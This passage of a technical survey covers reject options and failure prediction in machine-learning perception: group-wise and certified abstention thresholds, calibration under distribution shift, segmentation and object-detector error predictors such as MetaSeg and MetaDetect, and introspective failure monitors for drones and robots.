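| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. The third group gets worse. Raising the threshold lowers a group's accuracy whenever the answers it removes are right more often than the answers it keeps. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions with a certain shape, including the bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy for groups that score above 50% without refusals and reduces it for groups that score below 50%.

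A model that relies on a shortcut can have accuracy below 50% on some groups. Waterbirds, one of the five datasets, shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and a model that judges by the background will confidently misclassify many waterbirds on land. Real margin distributions can also be asymmetric, so even a group with 80% accuracy can lose accuracy as the model abstains more, if the errors on that group are confident and systematic.

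The choice of score affects which groups a model answers least often. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three published models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They set one threshold per model to accept about 80% of the images. When the score was the gap between the two largest logits, coverage of the least-answered group in Waterbirds was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average.

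They also compared each group's risk with a reference rule that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the score but ignores groups when choosing them. With OpenAI's CLIP model, the worst group's selective risk was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the reference rule, so the score concentrated accepted errors in that group. Using the largest logit instead cut the coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, the same change raised the worst group's risk by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A developer therefore can't pick the fairer score without data from the groups concerned.

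Changing the training may work better than changing the threshold. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any refusals, refusing more answers improved accuracy in every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves a similar result for models that meet a fairness criterion called sufficiency. A model meets it if, once its score is known, knowing the group gives no further information about the correct label. Both methods require group labels during development.

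### An audit of certified thresholds

Zhou and Wang tested how changing the groups affects certificates. They compared thresholds based only on the observed error rate with thresholds certified by Hoeffding's inequality, the exact binomial bound or the betting bound. The certified rules were allowed to exceed the limit in at most 10% of trials.

The 49–73% overrun rates mentioned earlier came from simulations with 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit. When the model misclassified a tenth of all inputs, the uncertified rule exceeded the limit in 49% of trials. In the same setting, the exact binomial rule never exceeded the limit, but it accepted only 0.8% of inputs. With a 10% limit, it accepted 54.5% of inputs and still never exceeded the limit.

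The audit also used recordings of seven types of machine, where an error means accepting a faulty machine as normal, and images from seven AI generators, where an error means accepting a fake as real. When Zhou and Wang split these data at random, the uncertified rule exceeded the error limit in 20–68% of trials on the recordings and 34–52% on the images, while the certified rules exceeded it in at most 2%.

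They then simulated six groups with different error rates and different score distributions. In the random split, all six groups appeared in both calibration and test data. In the grouped split, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of trials that exceeded the limit, with the average coverage in brackets where they reported it:

| Rule | Limit | Random split | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
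|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exact binomial | 10% | 0% (0.64) | 27% (0.62) | 1% (0.02) |
| Exact binomial | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% (0.56) | 16% (0.53) | 0% (0.02) |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Uncertified | 10% | 49% (0.80) | 49% (0.83) | 22% (0.61) |

Across all limits, the binomial and betting rules overran in at most 1% of trials with random splits and in 9–30% with new groups. A rate of 9% is within the permitted 10%, and 16 overruns in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 9%, but rates of 27% and above are clear failures. The same rules passed on random splits of the same data, so the new groups must be the cause, not a mistake in the bounds.

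A few hard groups accounted for most of the overruns on real data. On the machine recordings, with an error limit of 40%, the binomial rule overran in 63% of the trials that tested on valves and in none of the others. On the generated images, with a limit of 20%, it never overran when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it overran in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. The last result is probably based on about three trials, since only one of the 35 possible sets of three held-out generators consists of the three hardest.

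The last column of the table shows a cautious remedy. Zhou and Wang calculated a certified threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to everyone. Overruns fell to 7% or less, but at a 10% limit the binomial rule's coverage dropped from 0.62 to 0.02. Each group had only 200 calibration examples, and with the correction for three groups and 200 thresholds, the binomial rule needs 83 accepted examples with no errors from each group. The method also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups. The uncertified rule still overran in 22% of trials, even with the strictest group threshold.

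### Why neighbouring video frames count for less

A camera that films a sign for one second may record 30 images of it. If glare makes the classifier misread one frame, it will probably misread the next one too. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) notes that a calibration set from a single video typically violates exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples carries no information. The guarantees require at least this assumption, which is weaker than independence.

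Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of information. If n images come in clusters of m, and the errors on two images from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the error rate is about as uncertain as it would be with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. The German traffic-sign test set has 12,630 images in clusters of 30. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 3,200 independent images. With 0.5, they are worth about 800, and with 1 only 421, the number of physical signs.

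Correlated images can greatly weaken a certificate. A developer who sees no errors in 300 independent accepted images can certify, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on accepted images is at most 1%. But if the 300 images show ten different signs between them, and the classifier gets each sign either always right or always wrong, the developer has only ten independent results. The limit then rises to 26%.

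How strongly errors are related depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent, while errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur for as long as that car is in view. If 2% of frames are wrong, the probability of three wrong frames in a row is 0.0008% in the first case and could approach 2% in the second. Waiting for several frames to agree therefore protects a system much less against reflections than against rain.

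Testers can treat the cluster as the unit instead of the frame. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculated performance per recording for their main comparisons. Sahoo and colleagues placed each bird on four artificial backgrounds, so they resampled whole birds when estimating uncertainty. This approach gives realistic error bars but often reveals that the sample is small. Testers also have to keep each cluster whole when splitting the data, because a random split puts neighbouring frames in both the calibration and the test set, which makes the results a poor guide to performance on new roads.

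### Group-wise calibration

Better confidence scores alone don't solve these problems. Liang and colleagues designed scores for shifted inputs but left the choice of a threshold and a calibration set for future work.

One remedy is to give each group its own threshold instead of applying the strictest one to all. This requires calibration data from every group and a way to identify which group a new input belongs to.

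Separate thresholds can even increase coverage. Suppose a program reads equal numbers of dates and addresses from invoices, with error rates of 1% and 8%, and the limit is 2%. If the scores have the same distribution for both fields and don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either, any shared threshold gives an error rate of 4.5% among the program's answers, so it must refuse everything. With separate thresholds, it can answer all the dates. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) shows that whether separate thresholds help depends on the group sizes, how far each group's error rate is from the limit, and how well the score ranks errors within groups. A developer can estimate all of these from the calibration data.

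Certifying an error limit for each group requires more labelled data. Showing with 95% confidence that ten groups all meet a 1% limit takes at least 528 accepted examples from each group, with no errors among them. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class for a related method that attaches sets of possible labels to detected objects.

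*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, such as subjects divided by difficulty. If a question fails its own group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of the next larger group. With a single threshold for all groups, error exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. On a set of science questions, the tree kept two of the three language models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of those two models refused every question and the other still had some excess error in its worst group.

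The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It covers the questions that reach each level of the tree, so a small group's leftover questions can have a high error rate as long as the average over all groups' leftovers is acceptable. The method also divides δ by the number of groups but not by the 100 thresholds it tries for each group, which raises the same doubt as the search in SGR.

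### Weighting the calibration data

Weighting corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its input type's share in use divided by that type's share in calibration. In the winter example, the weight is 60/90 = 0.67 for day images and 40/10 = 4 for night images. The weighted error rate is (45 × 0.67 + 55 × 4) / 10,000 = 2.5%, the correct winter value. But because the night images have such large weights, the 10,000 accepted images give an estimate only about as precise as 5,000 equally weighted images would.

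This works under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the calibration data, since no weight can make up for a missing type of sign. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends a method for limiting the average loss per accepted answer so that it also works under covariate shift.

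A developer usually has to estimate the weights, which is harder than the example with only day and night suggests. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more calibration data, that truncating them usually adds bias, and that errors in estimated weights need to be controlled separately.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that must meet both a risk limit and a minimum coverage after a shift. They proved that if a developer knows only a ceiling on the weights, no procedure works for all such shifts, however much data it has. Certification is possible if the developer divides the inputs into cells beforehand, such as day and night, and can assume that only the share of each cell changes.

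Even then, the method rarely certified a threshold when it had to estimate the weights. It did so in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 when it was given the exact weights. Neither version violated its guarantee. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method certified no threshold. That is the right result when the evidence is too thin, but it leaves the operator without a usable threshold.

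### Recalibration in use

A system can also adjust its threshold as it runs. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) move the threshold after each accepted answer. In a simple version with a 1% target, an error raises the threshold by 0.99 of a step and a correct answer lowers it by 0.01. These balance when one accepted answer in 100 is wrong. Their own method shrinks the steps over time. It limits the share of errors among accepted answers for any sequence of inputs, even when video frames are correlated or the weather changes suddenly.

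However, the limit applies to the running average. If a system gives 900 correct answers during the day and then makes 10 errors in 100 answers at night, its average risk is 1%, but its risk at night is 10%. Humbert and colleagues also bound the risk at each moment, but only under further assumptions about how the data are generated.

The method also needs the correct label after each accepted answer. An electricity price forecast can be checked against the actual price a day later, but a car that accepts a wrong speed limit may never receive the correct one. People see the refused inputs, but those are a biased sample and provide little information about the accepted ones. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies learning when to refuse with only partial feedback.

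An operator can instead pay people to label samples of recent inputs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses such samples to calculate an upper bound on the selective risk that remains valid however often the operator checks it. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests for a change in the inputs. These tests need no labels, but they cannot establish whether the error rate has risen. For example, the classifier for the wildlife photographs described earlier was slightly more accurate after the shift.

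Labelling also takes time. The 299 or more error-free answers needed to confirm a 1% limit must all come from the new conditions. If conditions change at nightfall and the labels arrive the next morning, the system will have run all night with the old threshold.

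## Errors of object detectors and segmentation networks

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, and a segmentation network gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "person". Both can be partly right or miss an object entirely, so a tester has to decide what counts as one error before evaluating a reject option.

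### Pixels, segments, boxes and whole images

The smallest unit that can be flagged as an error is the pixel, which is wrong if its label is wrong. A segment is a connected region of pixels with the same predicted label, and an object detector's equivalent is a box. The largest unit is the whole image, which suits a hospital that has to keep or discard a complete outline of a tumour. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that there is no universal definition of a faulty segmentation, because the definition depends on what the segmentation is for.

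The choice of unit can reverse the verdict on a confidence score. Suppose a network segments a street image of about two million pixels and gets 100,000 of them wrong, mostly along the outlines of objects. The scene contains five pedestrians. The network finds four and labels the fifth, a distant figure of 600 pixels, as road with high confidence. It also outputs ten segments where no such object exists. A confidence score ranks those 600 pixels above all the correct ones and every other wrong pixel below them. With a threshold just under the lowest correct pixel, the results are:

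| Unit | Errors | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100,000 | 99,400 | 99.4% |
| False segments | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Missed pedestrians | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The pixel-level failure AUROC is 0.994, but the car gets no warning about the fifth pedestrian. Counting pixels weights each object by its area in the image, so the same person would count four times as much at half the distance.

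### Intersection over union

Boxes and segments rarely match the true object exactly. Testers measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the prediction and the true object share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and the true box is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't overlap. Testers commonly count a predicted box as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5.

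Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6 and the predicted box counts as correct. With a shift of 15 pixels, the IoU is 0.45 and the box counts as an error. For a distant pedestrian only 8 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels also gives an IoU of 0.45.

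Medical researchers more often use the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. An IoU of 0.6 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.75. Both measures are continuous, so a tester can also skip the threshold and treat 1 minus the score as the size of the error.

### MetaSeg

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, predict whether each segment is false. Their method, known as MetaSeg, is a failure predictor with four steps:

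1. **Pixel uncertainty.** For each pixel, calculate the entropy of the softmax outputs and 1 minus the margin between the two largest. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher means less certain.
2. **Segments.** Group neighbouring pixels with the same predicted label. Divide each segment into its interior, the pixels whose eight neighbours all belong to the segment, and its boundary.
3. **Features.** Average both measures over the segment, its interior and its boundary. Add the segment's size, the ratio of its size to its boundary, and its average softmax output for each label.
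4. **Prediction.** Use logistic regression to estimate whether the segment is false, meaning that it overlaps no true object of its class (IoU = 0). Use linear regression to estimate how large the overlap is.

Rottmann and colleagues compute separate features for a segment's boundary because uncertainty is usually high there even when the segment is correct. For the regression, they adjust the IoU so that a segment isn't penalized when, for example, a traffic light splits one stretch of trees into two predicted pieces.

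MetaSeg was tested on 500 street images from Cityscapes with two networks, Xception65 and the smaller and less accurate MobilenetV2. The baseline uses only a segment's average entropy. R² is the share of the variation in overlap that the regression explains.

| Network | False segments | AUROC, entropy → MetaSeg | R², entropy → MetaSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65 | 11,331 of 45,194 | 0.779 → 0.877 | 0.49 → 0.75 |
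| MobilenetV2 | 17,671 of 42,261 | 0.767 → 0.868 | 0.49 → 0.81 |

With Xception65, MetaSeg detected an average of 6,851 false segments and missed 4,480, a detection rate of 60%. With MobilenetV2, the detection rate was 85%, although the AUROC was slightly lower. The reported accuracies imply false-alarm rates of about 11% for Xception65 and 25% for MobilenetV2, so MetaSeg detected a larger share of MobilenetV2's false segments largely because it classified more segments as false.

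Entropy is also a weak baseline. For Xception65, the interior average of the other uncertainty measure has a correlation of −0.85 with the overlap. That average alone gives an R² of about 0.73, so most of the improvement from 0.49 to 0.75 comes from replacing entropy with a better measure. For MobilenetV2, the best single measure gives about 0.72, so the other features contribute more.

On brain scans, the AUROC was 0.92 for both networks tested, compared with 0.87 for entropy. The 89.4% accuracy for one network is less impressive, because calling every segment true would have been 88.3% accurate.

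### Which segments to keep

A failure predictor for segments is useful if it improves the choice of which ones to keep. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*. They call each connected region a component. As in MetaSeg, a component counts as a failure if it does not overlap a true object of its class. The system rejects the worst-scoring 10% of components in each image. Because it rejects the same number per image whichever score is used, no score can look better because more components were rejected or because rejections were concentrated on difficult images.

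They compared three scores on three segmentation networks. One is a failure probability p, which logistic regression estimates from a component's size, shape, softmax outputs and predicted class. Another is the failure probability from an adapted version of MetaSeg. The third is the entropy of p. Both predictors learned from 300 Cityscapes images. The table gives the average share of kept components that were false, on other Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a collection of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night:

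| Network and images | Entropy of p | MetaSeg | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 26.4% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| DeepLabV3, ACDC | 58.6% | 57.2% | 56.5% |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 38.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| SegFormer, ACDC | 56.1% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| OCRNet, Cityscapes | 28.8% | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| OCRNet, ACDC | 51.5% | 49.2% | 48.2% |

MetaSeg left fewer false components than the entropy of p in all 12 comparisons, which include two further sets of images. But entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so rejecting by entropy removes a component with a 50% chance of being false before one with a 95% chance. Entropy suits a different goal, which is to keep the components whose failure forecasts are most accurate. MetaSeg had no clear advantage over p itself in any comparison, and p was better by more than sampling error in ten of the 12. Since p is also a trained failure predictor with similar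 inputs, the result suggests that a system with one good predictor gains little from adding another.

Rejecting a tenth of the components can't remove most of the false ones when a quarter or more are false. With DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, 24.5% of the kept components were false, or about 22% of all components. Even if every rejected component had been false, the detection rate would have been about 31%. The same calculation for ACDC gives about 16%.

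A higher AUROC also didn't guarantee a better selection. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, MetaSeg had a slightly higher AUROC than p (0.842 versus 0.838), yet p left fewer false components. AUROC pools the components of all images, so crowded scenes have more influence, while the selection test counts each image equally. Kang and colleagues present this as a reason to test the selection itself, but don't claim to have found the cause.

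They also trained more flexible models on the 37 inputs behind p, splitting the original 300 images into training and test sets. Ranking components with these models reduced the log loss of the kept forecasts, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, by 0.002 to 0.004 (less than 1%) compared with ranking by the entropy of p. Log loss measures the accuracy of the failure forecasts, not the number of false components left, and improving one can worsen the other. In one test with MetaSeg on DeepLabV3, ranking by expected log loss instead of failure probability lowered the log loss but raised the share of false components from 24.7% to 26.5%.

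### MetaDetect

*MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) applies the same idea to boxes. An object detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and discards those below a score threshold. Several candidates usually remain around each object, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one, removes the others of the same class that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This step is called non-maximum suppression.

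A detector tends to propose many overlapping candidate boxes for a real object, so a final box that replaced few or no other candidates is more likely to be false. For each final box, MetaDetect records the number of candidates it replaced, how much their positions, sizes and scores vary, and how well they overlap the final box. With the box's own position, shape, score and class probabilities, this gives 46 features plus one for each class. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, then predicts whether the box's IoU is at least 0.5, or estimates the IoU itself.

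Schubert and colleagues tested two detectors on street images (KITTI) and two collections of everyday photographs (Pascal VOC and COCO). These are the results for boxes with a detector score of at least 0.5:

| Detector and images | AUROC, score → MetaDetect | R², score → MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.918 → 0.964 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 0.877 → 0.931 | 0.35 → 0.39 |
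| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.806 → 0.898 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 0.893 → 0.909 | 0.48 → 0.54 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.848 → 0.861 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

MetaDetect beat the score in every test, though its gains in AUROC were smaller with Faster R-CNN. Adding features from Monte Carlo dropout made no consistent difference. The paper's headline AUROC of 0.9993 comes from Faster R-CNN on KITTI with a score threshold of 10⁻¹², where the score alone reached 0.9982. At such a low threshold, most boxes are probably easy to recognize as false. Schubert and colleagues warn that this detector may have overfitted its training data.

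The score baseline could have been stronger because it used gradient boosting, which needs more data than linear regression to fit one input well. On KITTI, linear regression on the score gave an R² of 0.42 instead of 0.40, which cuts MetaDetect's gain over the baseline from about 5 points to 3.

Some boxes with an IoU of 0 and a high predicted quality contained real objects that annotators had missed. The method can therefore help find labelling mistakes, but these mistakes also make its measured error rate unreliable.

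In a car, rejecting a box can be less safe than keeping it. If the system deletes a correct box around a pedestrian because the box's predicted quality is low, it misses a pedestrian the detector had found. A rejected box therefore needs a fallback, such as treating the area as a possible obstacle until another sensor has checked it.

### Objects that the network missed

MetaSeg and MetaDetect can only rate what the network outputs. If a detector produces no box for a child, there is no score to compare with a threshold. In segmentation, the pixels of a missed pedestrian belong to another segment, such as the road. That segment overlaps the true road almost perfectly, so a good failure predictor rates it highly. Kang and colleagues exclude missed objects from their test for the same reason.

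Lowering a detector's confidence threshold recovers some missed objects, but the right threshold depends on the conditions. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a detector on Belgian traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 25% of the signs in normal test images, 50% with simulated rain and 60% with simulated fog. To miss only 25% in rain or fog, it would have had to accept every box it proposed.

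Rahman and colleagues instead built an alarm for missed signs. They had noticed that a missed sign often still causes strong activity at its location in the network's internal maps. The alarm finds active regions where the detector reported nothing. It summarizes each region by 4,640 numbers, one for the highest activation in each channel of those maps. A small classifier then predicts whether the region contains a missed sign.

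They compared it with two baselines that examine the boxes the detector rejected. One uses a sign classifier with Monte Carlo dropout and raises an alarm when the classifier is confident that it sees a sign. The other uses a network trained to recognize rejected boxes that contained a sign. The table gives precision, the share of alarms that were right, with thresholds set to catch 80% of the misses:

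| Belgian test images | Dropout baseline | Trained baseline | Alarm from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.9% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated rain | 12.7% | 40.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated fog | 9.0% | 26.0% | 76.5% |

The alarm also reached 90.8% precision on German street images, although neither it nor the detector was trained on any. This is strong evidence that a detector's internal activity contains information about traffic signs that its final output leaves out.

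The 80% covers only missed signs that left an active region matching the sign's position. If a detector misses 100 signs and 70 of them leave such a region, the alarm catches 56. It does not flag a missed sign that causes no activity. Precision also depends on how often the detector misses signs. If it missed a tenth as many and the number of false alarms stayed the same, precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

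*MetaFusion* (2019) looks for missed objects in segmentation by changing the rule that picks each pixel's label. The usual rule picks the most probable class, which favours common classes. MetaFusion first divides each probability by how common the class is. If a pixel has a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, and 30% of training pixels are road and 1% are person, the adjusted values are 3 and 10, so the label changes to person. This rule finds more people but also produces many false segments, so MetaFusion uses a classifier like MetaSeg to discard the additional segments that are probably false. The pedestrian labelled as road with a probability of 0.99 would still be missed if the remaining 0.01 is split among several classes.

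*Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) checks a segmentation network's output against the original photograph. A generative network, trained to produce realistic street images from label maps, creates an image from the predicted labels. If the segmentation network has labelled a pedestrian as road, the generated image should show empty road where the photograph shows a person. Another network learns to tell such differences from harmless ones, such as a car of another colour. It outputs a pixel-level error map and an estimated IoU for each class.

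To obtain enough errors for training, Xia and colleagues divided the Cityscapes training images into four parts and segmented each part with a network trained on the other three. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong pixels (higher is better). The third method uses the same comparison network without the drawing.

| Method | FCN-8 | DeepLab-v2 |
|---|---|---|
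| Softmax | 50.3% | 48.5% |
| ConfidNet's true-class probability | 48.5% | 45.6% |
| Photograph and predicted labels only | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| With the drawing | 55.5% | 50.0% |

With both segmentation networks, most of the gain over softmax comes from the drawing, but the gain is small for the more recent DeepLab-v2. The true-class probability did worse than softmax, unlike in Corbière and colleagues' own test on road scenes. Xia and colleagues suggest that this probability may be hard to estimate for every pixel of a large image.

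These figures are calculated over pixels, so they don't show how many missed pedestrians the method finds. Neither does the estimated IoU for each class, because one distant pedestrian hardly changes the IoU of all the people in an image. The drawing also led to slightly more false alarms. Xia and colleagues suspect this is because the generative network draws some correctly labelled regions badly.

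### One score for a whole image

A system that keeps or rejects whole segmentations needs a single score for each image. The simplest is the average confidence of all pixels, but this depends on the size of the object. Suppose two scans show square tumours 20 and 80 pixels wide, and only the outermost pixels of each tumour are uncertain. The smaller tumour has 76 uncertain pixels and the larger has 316, so the average uncertainty is about four times higher for the larger one, even if both outlines are equally good.

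Zenk and colleagues compared several ways of combining pixel scores on six sets of medical scans of brain tumours (in two versions), hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. Most of the test sets included scans from other hospitals or scanners, other types of tumour, or artificial distortions. The kidney test set came from the same source as its training data.

| Method | How it works | Result |
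|---|---|---|
| Average | averages the confidence of all pixels | usually among the worst |
| Without boundaries | leaves out a band around each outline | slightly better on some datasets |
| Worst patch | uses the small block with the lowest confidence | slightly better on some datasets |
| Regression forest | predicts the Dice score from features such as the confidence and size of the predicted object | better on most datasets, much worse on prostates |
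| Pairwise Dice | compares the outlines from several networks | best overall |

For pairwise Dice, five networks with different random starting points each segment the scan. The confidence score is the average Dice score across all ten pairs of results. This avoids much of the size problem because Dice measures disagreement relative to the size of the object. The regression forest probably failed on prostates because it had only 26 training cases.

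A segmentation is rarely completely right or wrong, so Zenk and colleagues define its risk as 1 minus its Dice score and average this over the accepted scans. They judge methods by AURC, partly because a rank correlation between confidence and quality doesn't measure how large the differences in quality are. For example, if four scans have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 and are ranked in the right order, swapping the first two lowers the rank correlation as much as swapping the last two. But the first swap raises the AURC from 0.335 to 0.435, while the second raises it only to 0.336.

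On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, pairwise Dice lowered the AURC by more than 0.1 compared with the average entropy from a single network, so the accepted outlines had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. Part of this improvement comes from the five networks together producing better outlines, but pairwise Dice also beat the other ways of combining scores when they used the same five networks. The ranking hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues repeated the test with a risk based on the distance between outlines, which suggests that pairwise Dice did not do well merely because the original risk was also based on Dice.

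The benchmark also included the Mahalanobis distance, which was the best detector of unfamiliar scans on most datasets but not among the best at detecting bad segmentations. Jaeger and colleagues found much the same for image classifiers.

Later comparisons have not settled on one method. *U-SEG* (2026) found no clear winner among uncertainty measures for failure detection in segmentation, and yet another measure was best for novelty detection. *Better than Average* (2026) tested scores that account for where in the image the uncertainty lies, for example by measuring how much of it falls within particular regions. One of these scores, GMM-All, beat the baselines on many datasets.

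A score for the whole image can also be high when the network misses a small object. If a scan shows one tumour of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, a network that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice score of 0.995. The segmentation is almost perfect by this definition of risk, so a selective predictor would accept it even with an ideal confidence score.

Pairwise Dice also fails when the networks make the same mistake. On some kidney scans, all five networks marked the same tissue outside the kidneys, so the score was high even though the outlines were obviously wrong. These errors were in-distribution, since the test scans were a random sample from the same collection as the training scans.

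## Monitors that predict perception failures in robots and vehicles

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box or segment to rate. For such cases, robotics researchers have built monitors that use a perception system's input or internal activations to predict that the system is about to fail. They call this introspection, or introspective perception. In a survey of automated driving, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman define it as a mechanism that continuously monitors perception to detect wrong decisions at run time.

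Most of these monitors are failure predictors, so they need examples of failures to learn from. A robot's camera records thousands of images an hour, far more than people can label. Many designs therefore use self-supervised labels, which a computer generates from other data, such as readings from a second sensor or the actions of a human driver.

### A drone in a forest

An early monitor relied on human labels. According to *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier in 2014 to predict from an image whether a vision system would fail on it. They tried it on image classification and segmentation, for which labelled data already existed.

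Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, replaced the human labels with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the views from two lenses. Their drone flew through a forest using only one forward camera, estimating depth from its images and choosing among 78 possible five-metre paths. On the flights that supplied the training data, the stereo camera produced a second depth map. The researchers used each map to sort the paths into safe and unsafe, and labelled each image with the share of paths for which the single-camera map gave the same result as the stereo map. A depth map with errors could therefore still count as good if the errors didn't change which paths were classed as safe.

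Daftry and colleagues' monitor takes the image and the motion between recent frames and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 50,000 images and validated it on 10,000, keeping neighbouring frames in the same set. If the score rose above 0.5, the drone interrupted its plan and moved without rotating for three seconds to get a better view.

With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres a second. The improvement over flying without the monitor was greater where the trees were denser. However, Daftry and colleagues compared flights that had both the alarms and the manoeuvres with flights that had neither, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from well-timed alarms and how much from the manoeuvres. They don't report a false-alarm rate for the flights because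 the drone had no correct depth map to check the alarms against.

Labels can also come from a system's past performance at a particular place. According to *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), Gurău and colleagues built a place-specific record of a vision system's performance, which the system can use to evaluate itself. Such a record covers only places the vehicle has visited before, but failures seem to recur at particular places. When Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped a car detector's probable errors in Oxford, several intersections had about twice as many per frame as others that looked similar.

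### Disagreement across time and between two views

Neither a place record nor a score for the whole image can point to the object that a detector missed. Ramanagopal and colleagues look for it by comparing the detector's outputs on two similar images:

1. **Propose.** A tracker follows each detected car into the next frame. Alternatively, a stereo depth map shifts each detection from the right image to the left one.
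2. **Match.** If no detection in the new image overlaps the expected position by at least 50%, the position becomes a possible miss.
3. **Filter.** A small classifier estimates whether the miss is real, from features such as the size of the box and its overlap with other boxes. It is needed because trackers drift and because the first detection may have been false.

The labels for the classifier came from a video game, where the computer knows the position of every car. The table gives the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) on real street images from KITTI:

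| Detector | Tracking: every disagreement → classifier | Stereo: every disagreement → classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.54 → 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

These scores cover only the possible misses that the first two steps propose. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't flag an object the detector never detects. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score from 84.0% to 87.5%. If RRC made no false detections, that gain would mean the system recovered only about a fifth of the cars RRC missed.

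The tracking version can also be late. If a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector first reports it ten frames later, a collision may already have happened. Tracking doesn't help during those ten frames because there is no earlier detection to follow.

### A depth sensor that teaches the monitor

Rabiee and Biswas worked with a wheeled robot that finds obstacles with two cameras. For training, they added a Kinect, a sensor that measures depth with infrared light. The cameras and the Kinect are each used to check whether the ten centimetres around each point on a grid in front of the robot are free. If the cameras show free floor but the Kinect shows an obstacle, the point is labelled "missed obstacle". The opposite case is labelled "false obstacle", and two more labels mark correct results.

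The monitor learns to predict these four labels from small patches of the left camera's image. Other robots can then use it without a Kinect, which makes the method cheap. The data covered 1.4 kilometres of driving and about six million patches, with separate trips for training and testing. Average accuracy over the four labels was about 90% and rose above 96% when Rabiee and Biswas dropped the 30% of patches with the least certain predictions. The most common causes of failure were reflections and the dark edges at the bottom of walls.

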